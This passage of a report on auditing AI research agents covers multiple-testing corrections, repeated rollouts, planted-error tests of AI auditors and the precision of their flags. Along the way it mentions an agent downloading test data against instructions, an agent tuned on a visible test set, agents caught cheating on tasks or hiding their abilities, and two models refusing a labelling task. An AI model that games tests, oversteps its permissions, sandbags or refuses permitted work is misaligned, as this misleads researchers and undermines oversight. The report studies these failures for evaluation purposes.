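The first k results then count as discoveries. With 166 tests, a p-value of 0.0039 would pass if at least 12 other tests had p-values that small or smaller, but would fail if it were the only small one. Whether CDO1 passes therefore depends on results that the report may leave out.

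Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but an agent chooses its next task based on the results so far. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) uses LORD, which sets the threshold for each test as it arrives. Each test uses up some of the permitted error, and each discovery restores some. In Sargsyan's example, the first threshold is 0.00027. After a discovery, the second rises to 0.00247, so a result with a p-value of 0.048 still doesn't count as a discovery. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the discoveries were false when every test used the 5% threshold, compared with about 1% under LORD.

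LORD's guarantee requires that the p-values of false hypotheses be independent of the others. Rollouts that keep analysing the same 16 cell lines violate this condition. Sargsyan solves this by giving each hypothesis its own held-out data, which the agent has not seen when it forms the hypothesis. Because an instruction not to look at these data is easy to break, the agent's code can run in an environment where the files do not exist. In tests, the code could not read the files even when it had their exact location.

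Held-out data would have been practical for the 248 prostate patients, but not for four cell lines. Such data also lose their value if the model has already been exposed to them elsewhere. All the datasets in the audit were public, and the papers about them were several years old, so hiding some of the files would not guarantee that Kosmos had no prior exposure to the results.

If no data are left to hold out, it is possible to measure the agent's selection directly. Gunsilius and colleagues restart the agent many times on random parts of the dataset and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Let p be the reported p-value, a₁ the share of restarts in which the agent repeats its choice when the result looks at least as good as the original, and a₀ the share when it looks worse. The corrected value is:

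p × a₁ / ( p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀ )

The correction was applied to an agent's analysis of how a higher minimum wage affected employment in fast-food restaurants. The agent repeated its choice in 12.6% of the favourable cases and 7.2% of the others, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated job programme, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

This took 640 restarts per finding, which would cost $128,000 at Kosmos's launch price of $200 a run. Restarting a single rollout would cost far less, but would not capture how Kosmos selects which rollouts to report. The method also fails if the agent rarely makes the same choice twice, which is a real risk with Kosmos because separate runs may arrive at different discoveries.

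Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests without being asked, but Gunsilius and colleagues found these corrections unreliable. In the job-programme simulations, no agent gave a corrected p-value as its main result. The agents also counted only the tests they had run, not the others they would have run on different data. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In other runs on parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction varied widely between runs.

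### What the auditor needs to see

To judge a striking result, an auditor needs a list of every test in the run with its p-value, including tests from rollouts the report does not cite. The list should also show how many candidates each search covered, such as how many genes Kosmos compared before naming CDO1. If the scientist ran the system several times, the auditor also needs the results of the other runs. Mitchener and colleagues mention that preliminary runs for three of their seven published discoveries gave different results depending on how they had prepared the data, but they do not show those results.

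Selective reporting is hard to detect from a report alone. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two other AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both favoured experiments with good scores on the test data, even if they had done badly in training or validation. An automated auditor that saw only the finished papers was right about such flaws 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

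Nusrat and Nusrat do not say in their paper how many tests Kosmos ran, or how many hypotheses it proposed besides the three they examined. They published the prompts they gave Kosmos and the reports it returned, so another auditor could look there for some of this information. They share their own analysis code only on request, which makes it harder to confirm whether they standardised the prostate score.

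### How independent the audit was

This audit was more independent than Edison's evaluation in several respects. Neither auditor worked for Edison, and they chose the datasets, claims and tests themselves, whereas Edison's own team had made many of the choices in its evaluation. The auditors also examined how many other genes would do as well as CDO1, which Edison's graders did not have to consider. Under Edison's instructions, a grader who recalculated CDO1's correlation and got 0.70 could mark the statement as supported.

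But the audit is weaker evidence of how accurate Kosmos is overall. It covers four claims in one field, compared with 102 statements in Edison's sample, and Nusrat and Nusrat do not explain how they chose the four. Auditors who look for interesting cases may choose claims unusually bold or easy to test. Nusrat and Nusrat also name no second analyst who repeated the work, and they knew which system had made the claims. They tested no literature statements.

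The auditors also used the same datasets as Kosmos, as they acknowledge, so a result peculiar to those cells or patients would pass their tests again. They did not trace the claims back through Kosmos's notebooks. On the p53 hypothesis, they write that Kosmos "likely rationalized" the link from known biology, although Kosmos's report and code could have shown what it did. The audit therefore shows that the evidence for this hypothesis was weak, but not whether Kosmos miscalculated a correlation, misread a correct one, or proposed the idea without testing it.

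## Repeating the analysis and trying new data

Testing Kosmos's hypotheses on new cells and patients could have revealed patterns that held only in the original ones. But new data are often expensive or don't exist, so evaluators often repeat part of the analysis instead. How much this proves depends on what they change.

### Five kinds of repetition

| Repetition | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
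|---|---|---|
| Same code, same data | Missing files, unrecorded settings, results that depend on a random seed | Mistakes in the code or the data |
| New rollout, same data | Slips in one program, such as swapped values | Habits of the model, faults in the dataset, chance patterns |
| Different method, same data | Results that depend on one statistical choice | Faults and chance patterns in the dataset |
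| New data | Chance patterns, quirks of the original sample | Biases that both datasets share |
| New experiment | Wrong claims about causes | Flaws in the new experiment's own design |

In the protein P example, rerunning the notebook would only repeat the faulty join, but a new rollout that started from the raw tables would probably expose it.

Suppose the join was right, but protein P's rise was just the largest to occur by chance among the 60 proteins. Every competent rollout would find the rise again, and so would most other statistical methods, because the pattern is present in those mice. It would probably disappear in a new batch. But if the rise was caused by temperature, because the laboratory always kept the mice on diet B in a warmer room, new mice from that laboratory would show it too. Only an experiment that separated diet from temperature would reveal that diet was not the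 cause.

One kind of repetition doesn't replace another. Running the old code on new data, for example, repeats any mistake in the code.

### How Edison rechecked two discoveries

Mitchener and colleagues describe repeat rollouts for two of their seven published discoveries. One, on Alzheimer's disease, used protein measurements from small pools of neurons. Researchers had arranged the pools along a scale called pseudotime, which roughly follows the build-up of the protein tau. Kosmos averaged the measurements of ten proteins from the material around cells into a single score. According to Kosmos, this score fell along the scale, and the fall became 3.47 times as steep after a breakpoint at a pseudotime of 0.5754.

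Edison had five new rollouts test this exact claim on the same data, and all five strongly supported it. Their agreement is weak evidence for the fall in abundance, because Kosmos had picked the proteins from a group that was less abundant late in pseudotime than early, so their average was almost bound to fall. The breakpoint was the more informative part of the claim, and Kosmos's test for it gave p = 0.017. Anyone who runs this test correctly on the same samples will get about 0.017, so the five agreements make a calculation error unlikely but don't reduce the probability that the breakpoint is a chance result.

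The agent also tried other methods. In one, it calculated the correlation between score and pseudotime in overlapping groups of 20 samples, and the pattern changed at about 0.57. The breakpoint is therefore probably not a by-product of the regression model Kosmos fitted, although it could still be specific to these samples.

For new data, Edison used a published dataset of gene activity in single neurons, some with tangles of tau and some without. This prompt named the ten genes and the groups to compare, but not the expected result. All five rollouts found that the score fell from healthy controls to neurons without tangles, and fell again in neurons with them. This was a much better test, but it supports only the fall in the score. Three groups cannot show the breakpoint that Kosmos used to date the change. The published p-value for the difference between neurons with and without tangles,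 about 3 × 10⁻⁹², also looks too small. It is plausible only if every neuron is treated as an independent observation, but neurons from the same brain resemble each other.

The other discovery was that ageing neurons in the entorhinal cortex lose their flippases while the brain's immune cells prepare to engulf them. All five rollouts on the original mouse data supported this, as did all five on another group's mouse data, where the changes were smaller. Four of five rollouts on human Alzheimer's data also supported it. The human analysis compared people without tau in the cortex with people at the stage when tau first appears in the entorhinal cortex, so it extended a claim about ageing to a disease.

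Mitchener and colleagues do not describe what the fifth rollout found or explain how they decided whether a rollout supported a claim with several parts. The counts are also imprecise because there were so few rollouts. Wilson's 95% interval is 38 to 96% for four out of five, and 57 to 100% for five out of five. These intervals estimate how often the agent would agree with the claim, not how likely the claim is to be true.

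### What stating the claim does

In the flippase tests, the prompt stated the "core hypothesis" in full, including a "systemic flippase collapse". Stating a claim is useful because each rollout might otherwise investigate something different. On new data, fixing the claim beforehand also stops the agent from searching for any result that happens to be significant.

But an agent that knows the expected answer can choose the genes, cells and statistical test that produce it, and can read an unclear result as support. How much this matters depends on how often the agent would also support a false claim. Suppose it supports a true claim 95% of the time. If it supports false claims half the time, five agreements in a row are about 25 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one:

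(0.95 / 0.50)⁵ ≈ 25

If the prompt makes the agent support 90% of false claims, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the five agreements provide almost no evidence for the claim. Even these ratios are too high, because the calculation treats five rollouts of one agent as independent.

An evaluator can measure how often rollouts confirm a false claim by giving other rollouts false versions of the original, for example that flippase activity rises with age or that the breakpoint is at 0.35. Mitchener and colleagues report no such control. Asking a neutral question, such as how flippase activity changes with age, would also help.

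Testing a stated claim is different from repeating a whole run. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs may arrive at different discoveries, but do not report how often runs agree. A claim could therefore pass every recheck even if most runs on the same data would never propose it. It could still be true, since a rich dataset can contain many true findings. But a finding that several runs reach without a hint has passed a harder test than a recheck.

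The paper includes one repeated run. The nervous-system data came from a preprint posted in February 2025, which may have been in the training data of the models behind Kosmos. Edison reran Kosmos with models from before that date, and it again found the preprint's two main patterns, so training on the preprint is unlikely to explain them.

### Sixteen agents and one incomplete crystal

*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026) reports an investigation that 16 AI agents each carried out in full. Each agent was a separate session of Claude Opus 5 with the same instructions, budget and database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals that can store gas. The task was to find the crystal that could store and release the most methane in a simulation.

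The agents used very different methods. Some trained models to predict a crystal's capacity, some ran quick, rough simulations of as many crystals as possible, and others worked through candidates one by one or redesigned existing crystals. Each reported screening between 106 and 5,006 crystals. Even so, 11 of the 16 reported the same copper-based crystal, with a capacity of about 200 cm³ of methane per cm³ of crystal. Kim separately simulated 2,344 crystals, and each of the nine best had been reported by at least one agent.

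But 15 of the 16 agents named a different entry as the best in the database, with a capacity of about 207. The real material has negatively charged ions between its layers, but the database's curation had removed them from the entry along with leftover solvent. The simulation counted the resulting empty space as room for methane. The sixteenth agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined the entry.

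Closer agreement between values would not have shown whether an entry was sound. The agents' values for the faulty entry ranged from 206.7 to 207.2, while ten values for the sound copper crystal ranged from 198.9 to 200.1. A majority vote among any three of the agents would have chosen the faulty entry.

Kim required eight of the agents to pass a set of checks, which included rerunning the final calculation. All eight reran it, but seven of them still named the faulty entry. Of the eight agents without this requirement, one reran the calculation. At least ten agents noticed oddities such as exposed copper atoms or a very low density, and took them as reasons for the high capacity. One agent calculated that the copper atoms carried a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file.

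The data itself needed to be checked. Before the experiment, Kim had added up the charges in each entry and found at least 406 entries that did not balance. The agents did not receive a list of these entries.

Kim concludes that agreement among repeated agents shows that a result is stable but does not independently confirm it. Kim's separate simulations are also limited because they used the same database and physical assumptions. They confirm that the agents searched well, but not that the copper crystal would hold 200 cm³ of methane in a laboratory. Similarly, Edison's five same-data rollouts all relied on a pseudotime order that researchers had already calculated, so an error in that order would have affected all five.

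### Reproducing 2,190 published claims

Agents can also repeat published analyses. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) built SEER-Repro, a benchmark drawn from 20 papers that use a large US cancer registry. They split the papers' findings into 2,190 claims, each with a single number or conclusion to check. They gave an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol the papers, the registry data and the manuals, and it wrote its own analysis code. The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4%), came close on 76 (3.5%) and failed to reproduce 420 (19.2%).

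For most numbers, the verdict depends on the relative error:

|new value − published value| / |published value|

A numerical claim counts as "reproduced" if the error is at most 5%, and as "close" if it is between 5% and 10%. A conclusion in words counts as "reproduced" only if it is equivalent to the published one, and it cannot be rated "close". The match rate for numerical claims depends heavily on the tolerance. Of the 1,695 numerical claims, the agent matched 57.6% to within 1%, 76.6% to within 5% and 81.1% to within 10%.

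This is stricter than Edison's rule for data-analysis statements. If an expert found a 7% rise in protein P instead of 12%, the relative error would be 42%, and the claim would fail. But a relative tolerance can be too loose. A published risk ratio of 1.04 and a new one of 0.99 differ by less than 5%, although the first means a higher risk and the second a lower one.

Because the agent could see the published answers, its own assessment does not decide whether a claim passes. A separate language model reads the agent's report, extracts the result and checks whether the method fits the claim. It also looks for signs that the agent recalled, copied or looked up the answer instead of computing it. Ordinary code then compares the result with the published answer. If the method is wrong or unclear, the claim fails even when the number matches.

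This grader sees the agent's report but not the full code, so it can miss a description that contradicts the code. Shen and colleagues found that this can happen even when the numbers reproduce. An agent could also try several definitions of the patient group until one gave the published number.

Liu and colleagues attribute 251 of the 420 failures to unavailable or revised data, 47 to papers that did not specify the analysis well enough, and 28 to unavailable software. They attribute another 48 to the agent's mistakes and 20 to suspected errors in extracting or grading the claims. The other 26 have no clear cause. None of the identified causes is a mistake by a paper's authors, although some of the unexplained failures could be. In this report's terms, most of the failed claims are therefore uncertain rather than false.

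### Other reasonable analyses

A claim can be reproducible and still depend on one debatable choice, such as which patients to include. To examine this, Liu and colleagues first asked two agents to study each paper's topic from a neutral prompt that did not give the findings. Of the 40 reports, 39 were comparable with the papers, and none contradicted a paper's central conclusion. This is reassuring, but the models may have known the papers from training, since half were among the most cited of the eligible papers. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the reports, half of which it had written.

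Several agents then reran the analysis for the 579 findings whose every claim the agent had reproduced, changing one analytical choice at a time. A model scored each change in a conclusion from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning a major change. At least one agent found a major change for 55 findings (9.5%), but two or more agents did so for only 14.

An expert co-author examined ten of the high-scoring cases. Nine did not show an important change under a defensible alternative, and one needed further review. In one of the nine, an agent redefined bone cancer, which added 3,974 records and changed the finding from a lack of progress in survival to a significant improvement. The expert judged the original definition more defensible.

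The remaining case concerned a rare melanoma of the head and neck. The paper attributed its rise mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity. An agent compared the trend there directly with the trend elsewhere and found no significant difference (p = 0.46). The paper may have overstated the contrast, although this result doesn't prove that the trends are equal.

The findings therefore look fairly robust, and most of the agents' alarms look false. But with only ten cases, finding one real problem is compatible with a rate anywhere from 2% to 40%. The test also left out the 322 findings that the agent could not fully reproduce, which may be more fragile. Changing one choice at a time can also miss a conclusion that changes only when two choices change together.

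### How far SEER-Repro can serve as a yardstick

SEER-Repro's grading rules would transfer well to agent-written reports, but its 77.4% reproduction rate would be too low a target. Missing data, vague methods and unavailable software caused 326 of the 420 failures, and these problems should be rare in a new agent report that comes with its dataset and notebooks. The agent reproduced about 91% of the remaining claims, so a new report that scored only 77% under the same rules would deserve suspicion.

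Kosmos's score for data-analysis statements cannot settle how it would compare, because Edison's rule was looser.

The 20 papers also give a rough estimate of how similar verdicts within one document are. The share of claims reproduced ranged from 53% to 99.5% across papers, which corresponds to an r of about 0.09. If r were the same for Edison's three reports, the wider of the two intervals given above for Kosmos's overall accuracy, 60 to 91%, would be the better one. But part of the variation between papers comes from missing historical data, so r could well be lower for Kosmos.

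In SEER-Repro, an AI system repeated analyses that people had done, so the two were less likely to make the same mistake. If one model both writes a report and reproduces it, as in Edison's repeat rollouts, it may make the same mistake both times. The evaluator should at least use a different model for the reproduction, and preferably ask a person to check how the agent prepared the data.

### New people and scrambled data

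In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source research agent in several of these ways. Early on, while improving their instructions to it, they ran it ten times on data from 325 people in a study of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. The runs exposed several mistakes in handling the data. The agent read blank cells as zeros, so it classified people without a brain scan as free of amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the disease. It also counted duplicate records as separate people.

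Repetition helped here because experts compared the outputs with what they knew about the study. If every run had treated blanks as zeros, the runs would have agreed, and without the experts' comparison the error could have gone unnoticed.

In another case, the agent built a model to predict survival from proteins in the blood of 500 people. Its instructions were to train the model on half of them and test it on the rest. The model reached a concordance index of 0.796 in the test half, compared with 0.615 for a model that used only age and sex. A simpler score based on nine markers reached 0.740. The protein model also scored higher in all 100 other random splits, by an average of 0.200.

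The 100 splits all reuse the same 500 people, so they are not independent confirmations. The agent also had the test half and was told to maximise the score on it, which could have led it to keep whichever model did best there. The baseline of 0.615 seems low, since age normally predicts death well in a group aged 18 to 99, and a weak baseline would exaggerate the benefit of the proteins.

*An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026, reports that the model predicted survival in a hidden evaluation cohort. This is stronger evidence than the result from the March preprint's split, where the test half was visible. The 0.796 comes from that split, not from the hidden cohort.

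Roberts and colleagues also tested the agent on scrambled data, a kind of control that Edison's rechecks lacked. The agent first proposed hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from the gene activity of 99 patients. It then tested them on 162 samples from another dataset and on the scrambled data, which served as a simple null model. It found support for the hypotheses in the real data and rejected them in the scrambled data, whereas an agent that merely agreed with its prompt would have supported them in both.

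### When only an experiment will do

More data of the same kind often cannot settle a claim about causes. In the run on heart muscle scarring, Kosmos concluded that higher levels of the protein SOD2 in the blood may reduce scarring. Human analysts got nearly the same effect, −0.258 compared with Kosmos's −0.231. But they used the same genetic data and general method, which infers causes from inherited differences in protein levels. If a genetic variant affects the heart by a route other than SOD2, both analyses could be wrong in the same way.

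A direct test would be to change SOD2 levels in animals and measure the scarring. Mitchener and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that laboratory experiments were under way to test Kosmos's proposed mechanisms.

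## Using AI auditors and testing them first

An average Kosmos run produces 166 data analyses in at most 12 hours. An expert who needs two hours for each would take 332 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to redo them. Experts were scarce even before such agents existed. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, point out that scientific output grows exponentially while the pool of people who can find its errors stays limited. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report using AI to generate 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026 and being unable to afford skilled reviewers for all of them.

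The alternative is an AI auditor, a language model that reads a report along with the agent's files and decides which claims hold up. Investigators already depend on such auditors when there is too much to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. METR warned that it had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review without questioning it. An auditor with that habit could pass a wrong claim because the agent defended it confidently in its notes.

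### How to test an auditor

An evaluator can test an auditor by planting errors in a finished report. The evaluator alters some claims so that they contradict the agent's files, then asks the auditor for a verdict on every claim. In the protein P example, the evaluator might change the 12% rise to 21%, delete the words "in old mice", or add that a second group of mice confirmed the result. The evaluator then uses the verdicts to calculate the auditor's recall and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound claims it flags.

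The evaluator should then repeat the test, giving the auditor only the report and not the agent's files. An auditor may spot an altered sentence without checking any evidence, because the sentence sounds implausible or contradicts the next paragraph. If the auditor does almost as well this way, the test mostly measured proofreading.

Running the auditor several times on the same claims is also worthwhile, because its verdicts may vary. *Veritas* (2026) examines the official scoring methods of six AI benchmarks, one of which uses a language model as its judge. Given identical input, that judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks (14%). On 47 tasks, it rejected a correct answer that the researchers had merely reworded.

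### Fifty claims from each of three systems

*DiscoveryAgent*, published in November 2026, reports a planted-error test on long research runs. The research system it describes, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves a checkpoint after every step so an auditor can retrace the work. Its developers compared its records with those of Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent they had prompted to keep working. All three systems had built a program that sorts stars of varying brightness into seven types.

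The developers extracted 50 claims from each system's final report and used Claude models to corrupt 25 of them. They did this five times, with a different selection each time. Some corruptions changed a number or a sample size, and others exaggerated an effect, misdescribed the method or removed a stated limitation. The auditors were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so no model had to find errors planted by its own family. The auditors could read the files but had no internet access. They labelled each claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain", and only "misrepresented" counted as finding an error. "Misrepresented" means only that the claim contradicts the agent's own records, so it is narrower than "false".

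As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 errors and wrongly flagged one sound claim would score 0.96. Sol scored lower on the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, and those scores fell further when the developers used the other two versions, Terra and Luna.

With the report alone, Sol's F1 scores were 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Half the claims were corrupt, so an auditor that flagged all 50 would have scored 0.667. Sol must therefore have flagged few claims. If none of its flags were false alarms, it found about four, two and five of the 25 errors, respectively. The errors were evidently hard to spot from the wording, so Sol's high score with the records came from consulting them.

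Access to the underlying material also helps AI reviewers of ordinary software. OpenAI trained a dedicated code reviewer and found that its recall and precision improved when it could search the whole repository and run the code.

### Errors that the auditors missed

The way records are organised affects whether auditors catch errors. One corrupted claim from Kosmos gave the coverage of a colour band in the star data as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary of the dataset pointed to another output for the true value. Another claim said the program confused two rare types of star 34% of the time, when the correct rate was 43%. Five of nine auditors caught that error, and the correct value was in the notebook's output but not in the main table of results.

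In the coding agent's records, several summaries mixed scores from different versions of the model, and an agent writing its own report could misattribute a number in the same way. Auditors caught an inflated score in seven of nine attempts, but all three missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments, and a removed warning is also hard to detect because every remaining sentence may be correct. One remedy would be for the auditor to list the warnings in the files first, then look for each one in the report.

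These examples suggest storing each result in one place, with its value, the version of the model that produced it and any caveats. Even with Kosmos's separate packages, an auditor may have to search a notebook or follow a reference to another file.

The comparison between systems is less certain, because the people who designed the test also built DiscoveryAgent, the system that scored best. As precautions, they used the same auditors and the same number of errors for all three systems, and had language models rate the difficulty of each error with its source system hidden. DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained among errors of similar difficulty. But the test used one run per system on one dataset, so another run of Kosmos might have left clearer records. The five selections also all reused the same 50 claims.

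The scoring may also have put Kosmos at a disadvantage. It treated every unaltered claim as correct, but Kosmos's original report could have contained mistakes. If an auditor flagged one, the scoring would have counted it as a false alarm. The more original mistakes a report contains, the worse its auditor appears, so a person should check the flags on unaltered claims before anyone calculates precision.

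*DiscoveryAgent* acknowledges that a claim can match the records and still be wrong. But an auditor, especially one directed by a scientist, can also look for faults in the analysis itself.

In a genetics project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names. It had treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as relatives, which undermined that round's conclusion. In another audit, a researcher traced suspicious predictions about proteins to test data that the agent had downloaded against instructions. The developers restored an earlier checkpoint and repeated the later work. Neither error was planted, but the paper does not estimate how many real errors the auditors missed.

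### Eight people and 36 planted errors

The developers also tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They had language models suggest 75 errors to plant in a paper describing an earlier DiscoveryAgent run on proteins. After removing duplicates, easy errors and those almost impossible to find in the time allowed, they planted the remaining 36. They randomly assigned eight machine-learning researchers to two groups of four and gave each person an hour to review the paper.

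| | With an audit agent | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Material besides the paper | Code, checkpoints, audit agent | Code |
| Findings reported | 33 | 21 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 14 (42%) | 1 (5%) |
| Planted errors found per person, of 36 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

The study counted only findings that matched its list of planted errors, so the 42% is not the precision of the group with the audit agent. The group's other 19 findings could be false alarms or genuine faults that nobody had planted. The table shows that people with an audit agent found less than a tenth of the planted errors in their hour.

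A study of eight people is too small to show how large the benefit is. According to the abstract, the audit agents helped scientists find 14 times as many errors, but the group without them found only one error. If that group had found two, the ratio would have been seven. Eight people can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even if everyone with an audit agent had found more errors than everyone without one, the two-sided p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

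The group without an audit agent was also forbidden to use any AI tools, so the study compares AI help with no AI help. It can't show whether DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and interface are better than giving a reviewer an ordinary coding agent and a folder of files. A third group with that setup would have answered the question.

### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed automated auditors for their 1,000 papers, so they built a benchmark to test the auditors. The benchmark uses a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), for studies that estimate the effect of a policy such as a tax or subsidy. If a paper states that it used census data and a particular regression method, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02, an auditor should be able to check each part of that statement.

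A study published in September 2026 tested AI auditors on papers with one planted error. The first "reasoning" models, from eighteen months earlier, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 99%. The lowest price at which an auditor could find half the errors fell about 90-fold within a year, so cost is now a much weaker reason to audit a report only once.

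Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision with an expert's help, but the auditor in that test was Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they selected it. The 99% recall and the precision result therefore come from different auditors.

The single-error papers are also easier to audit than a typical agent report. An average Kosmos narrative has about five errors, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one. They tested this on 18 of the 80 auditor set-ups in the main benchmark, which did not include all of the newest. An auditor might concentrate on the first serious problem it finds and neglect the others. Requiring a verdict on every claim, as in the DiscoveryAgent test, could make this less likely.

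Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the auditors' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to be used for deciding when human review is unnecessary. If the scores were well calibrated, verdicts given with 90% confidence would be right about 90% of the time, and a person could skip reviewing the most confident ones.

CRED measures only the types of errors on its list, which its creators expect to grow. They had also run auditors over all 1,000 AI-written papers but were still analysing the results in September. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, an older benchmark from May 2025, collected 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model tested found more than about 21% of them, while models from roughly the same period found about 30% of CRED's planted errors. The comparison is rough because the papers and fields differ, but errors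 that authors and reviewers have already missed are probably harder to find than planted ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 21% is a poor guide to current auditors, but it is a reason to test them on real errors too.

### Studies that do not replicate

Another way to avoid planted errors is to use real claims that people have already tested. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 claims from published papers in fields such as economics and psychology. Research teams had tested each claim on new data, after writing down what would count as success, and 20 met the criteria while 19 did not. The Center for Open Science, which leads the project, explains that this mix forces agents to recognise results that fail to hold. If every claim had replicated, an auditor that always approved would have had a perfect score.

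An agent receives the paper, the claim and the new data, and usually the human team's code. It plans and runs the analysis, then decides whether the claim met the criteria, which typically require a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. A claim that meets the criteria is roughly "supported", while one that fails can be "false", or "uncertain" because the new sample may be too small to reveal a real effect.

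| Model | Carrying out the analysis (score out of 100) | Agreement with the human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 77% |
| o3 | 95 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 | 49% |

GPT-5-mini did no better than always giving the same answer, which would score about 50%. GPT-5's 77% is 30 of 39 claims, with a 95% Wilson interval of 62% to 87%. All four models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

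The difference between the two columns is likely to stay relevant. GPT-5 and o3 were almost equally good at running the analysis, but GPT-5 disagreed with the human verdict on nine claims and o3 on 13. Nguyen and colleagues attribute wrong decisions to misread results, departures from the plan and small differences in the code. For example, translating the original code into Python often helped it run, but sometimes changed the numbers. GPT-5 also agreed with the human teams less often when it had to write the code itself. An auditor's statement that it successfully reran an analysis is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right.

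The agents struggled most with finding new data. In a separate test on 19 studies, GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 studies and all the required sources for only three. A scientist who wants an auditor to test a claim on new data should probably supply the data.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an auditor finds 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims. How far to trust one of its flags depends on the base rate, the share of claims that were wrong to begin with. For 2,000 claims:

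| Share of claims that are wrong | Errors flagged | Sound claims flagged | Flags that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 950 | 50 | 95% | 50 |
| One in five | 380 | 80 | 83% | 20 |
| One in twenty | 95 | 95 | 50% | 5 |

The auditor is equally good in every row. In the last row, sound claims outnumber errors so much that 5% of the sound claims equals 95% of the errors in number.

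Planted-error tests often contain far more errors than a real report, so their precision and F1 scores can be misleading. In the DiscoveryAgent test, half the claims were corrupt. An auditor that finds 24 of 25 errors and wrongly flags one of 25 sound claims would have an F1 score of 0.96 on that test. If one claim in twenty were wrong, the same auditor's F1 score would be about 0.71, and 44% of its flags would be false alarms. Evaluators should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, so readers can calculate the precision for their own reports.

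Kosmos's published accuracy puts it close to the middle row. In a narrative with five errors among 25 claims, the auditor would raise about six flags, and nearly five would be right. At the accuracy Edison's graders measured for each type of statement, about 76% of flags on data-analysis statements would be right, compared with 93% on interpretations. These percentages assume that the auditor judges both types equally well, which is doubtful because judging an inference takes more than comparing a number with a file.

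When errors are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than finding the last few errors. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires many sound claims. Even if an auditor flags none of 60 sound claims, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 6%.

Most auditors can be adjusted to miss fewer cases of misbehaviour in exchange for more false alarms, or the reverse. Hall and Thompson tested several models on records of AI agents that human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. With false alarms held at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the labelling.

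Having the auditor check every claim twice and counting only claims flagged both times can remove many false alarms. If its mistakes on the two passes are independent, recall falls from 95% to 90% and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. With one claim in twenty wrong, 95% of flags would then be right, up from 50%. The real improvement will be smaller because a model tends to repeat its own misreadings. A different model is a better choice for the second pass because two models can reach quite different verdicts. The two judges in the study of misattributed numbers did so on eight of 30 papers.

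Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are better at estimating how common a problem is than at catching every case. The same approach can estimate statement accuracy. If f is the share of claims flagged, a the false-alarm rate and r the recall, the share of claims that are wrong is approximately:

(f − a) / (r − a)

Suppose an auditor catches 95% of wrong claims and also flags 5% of correct ones. If it flags 23% of a report's claims, the estimated share of wrong claims is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 20%. But if the 95% recall was measured on planted errors and the auditor finds only 70% of real ones, the estimate should be 28%. Recall should therefore be measured on errors that experts have found in earlier reports by the same system, if there are enough of them.

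## How errors carry through a long run and how to limit them

A mistake in a single analysis usually spoils one result, but an early mistake in a long run can also affect which tasks the agent sets next and what those tasks assume. By the time an auditor reads the finished report, the agent has already built on its mistakes.

### From a provisional result to a firm conclusion

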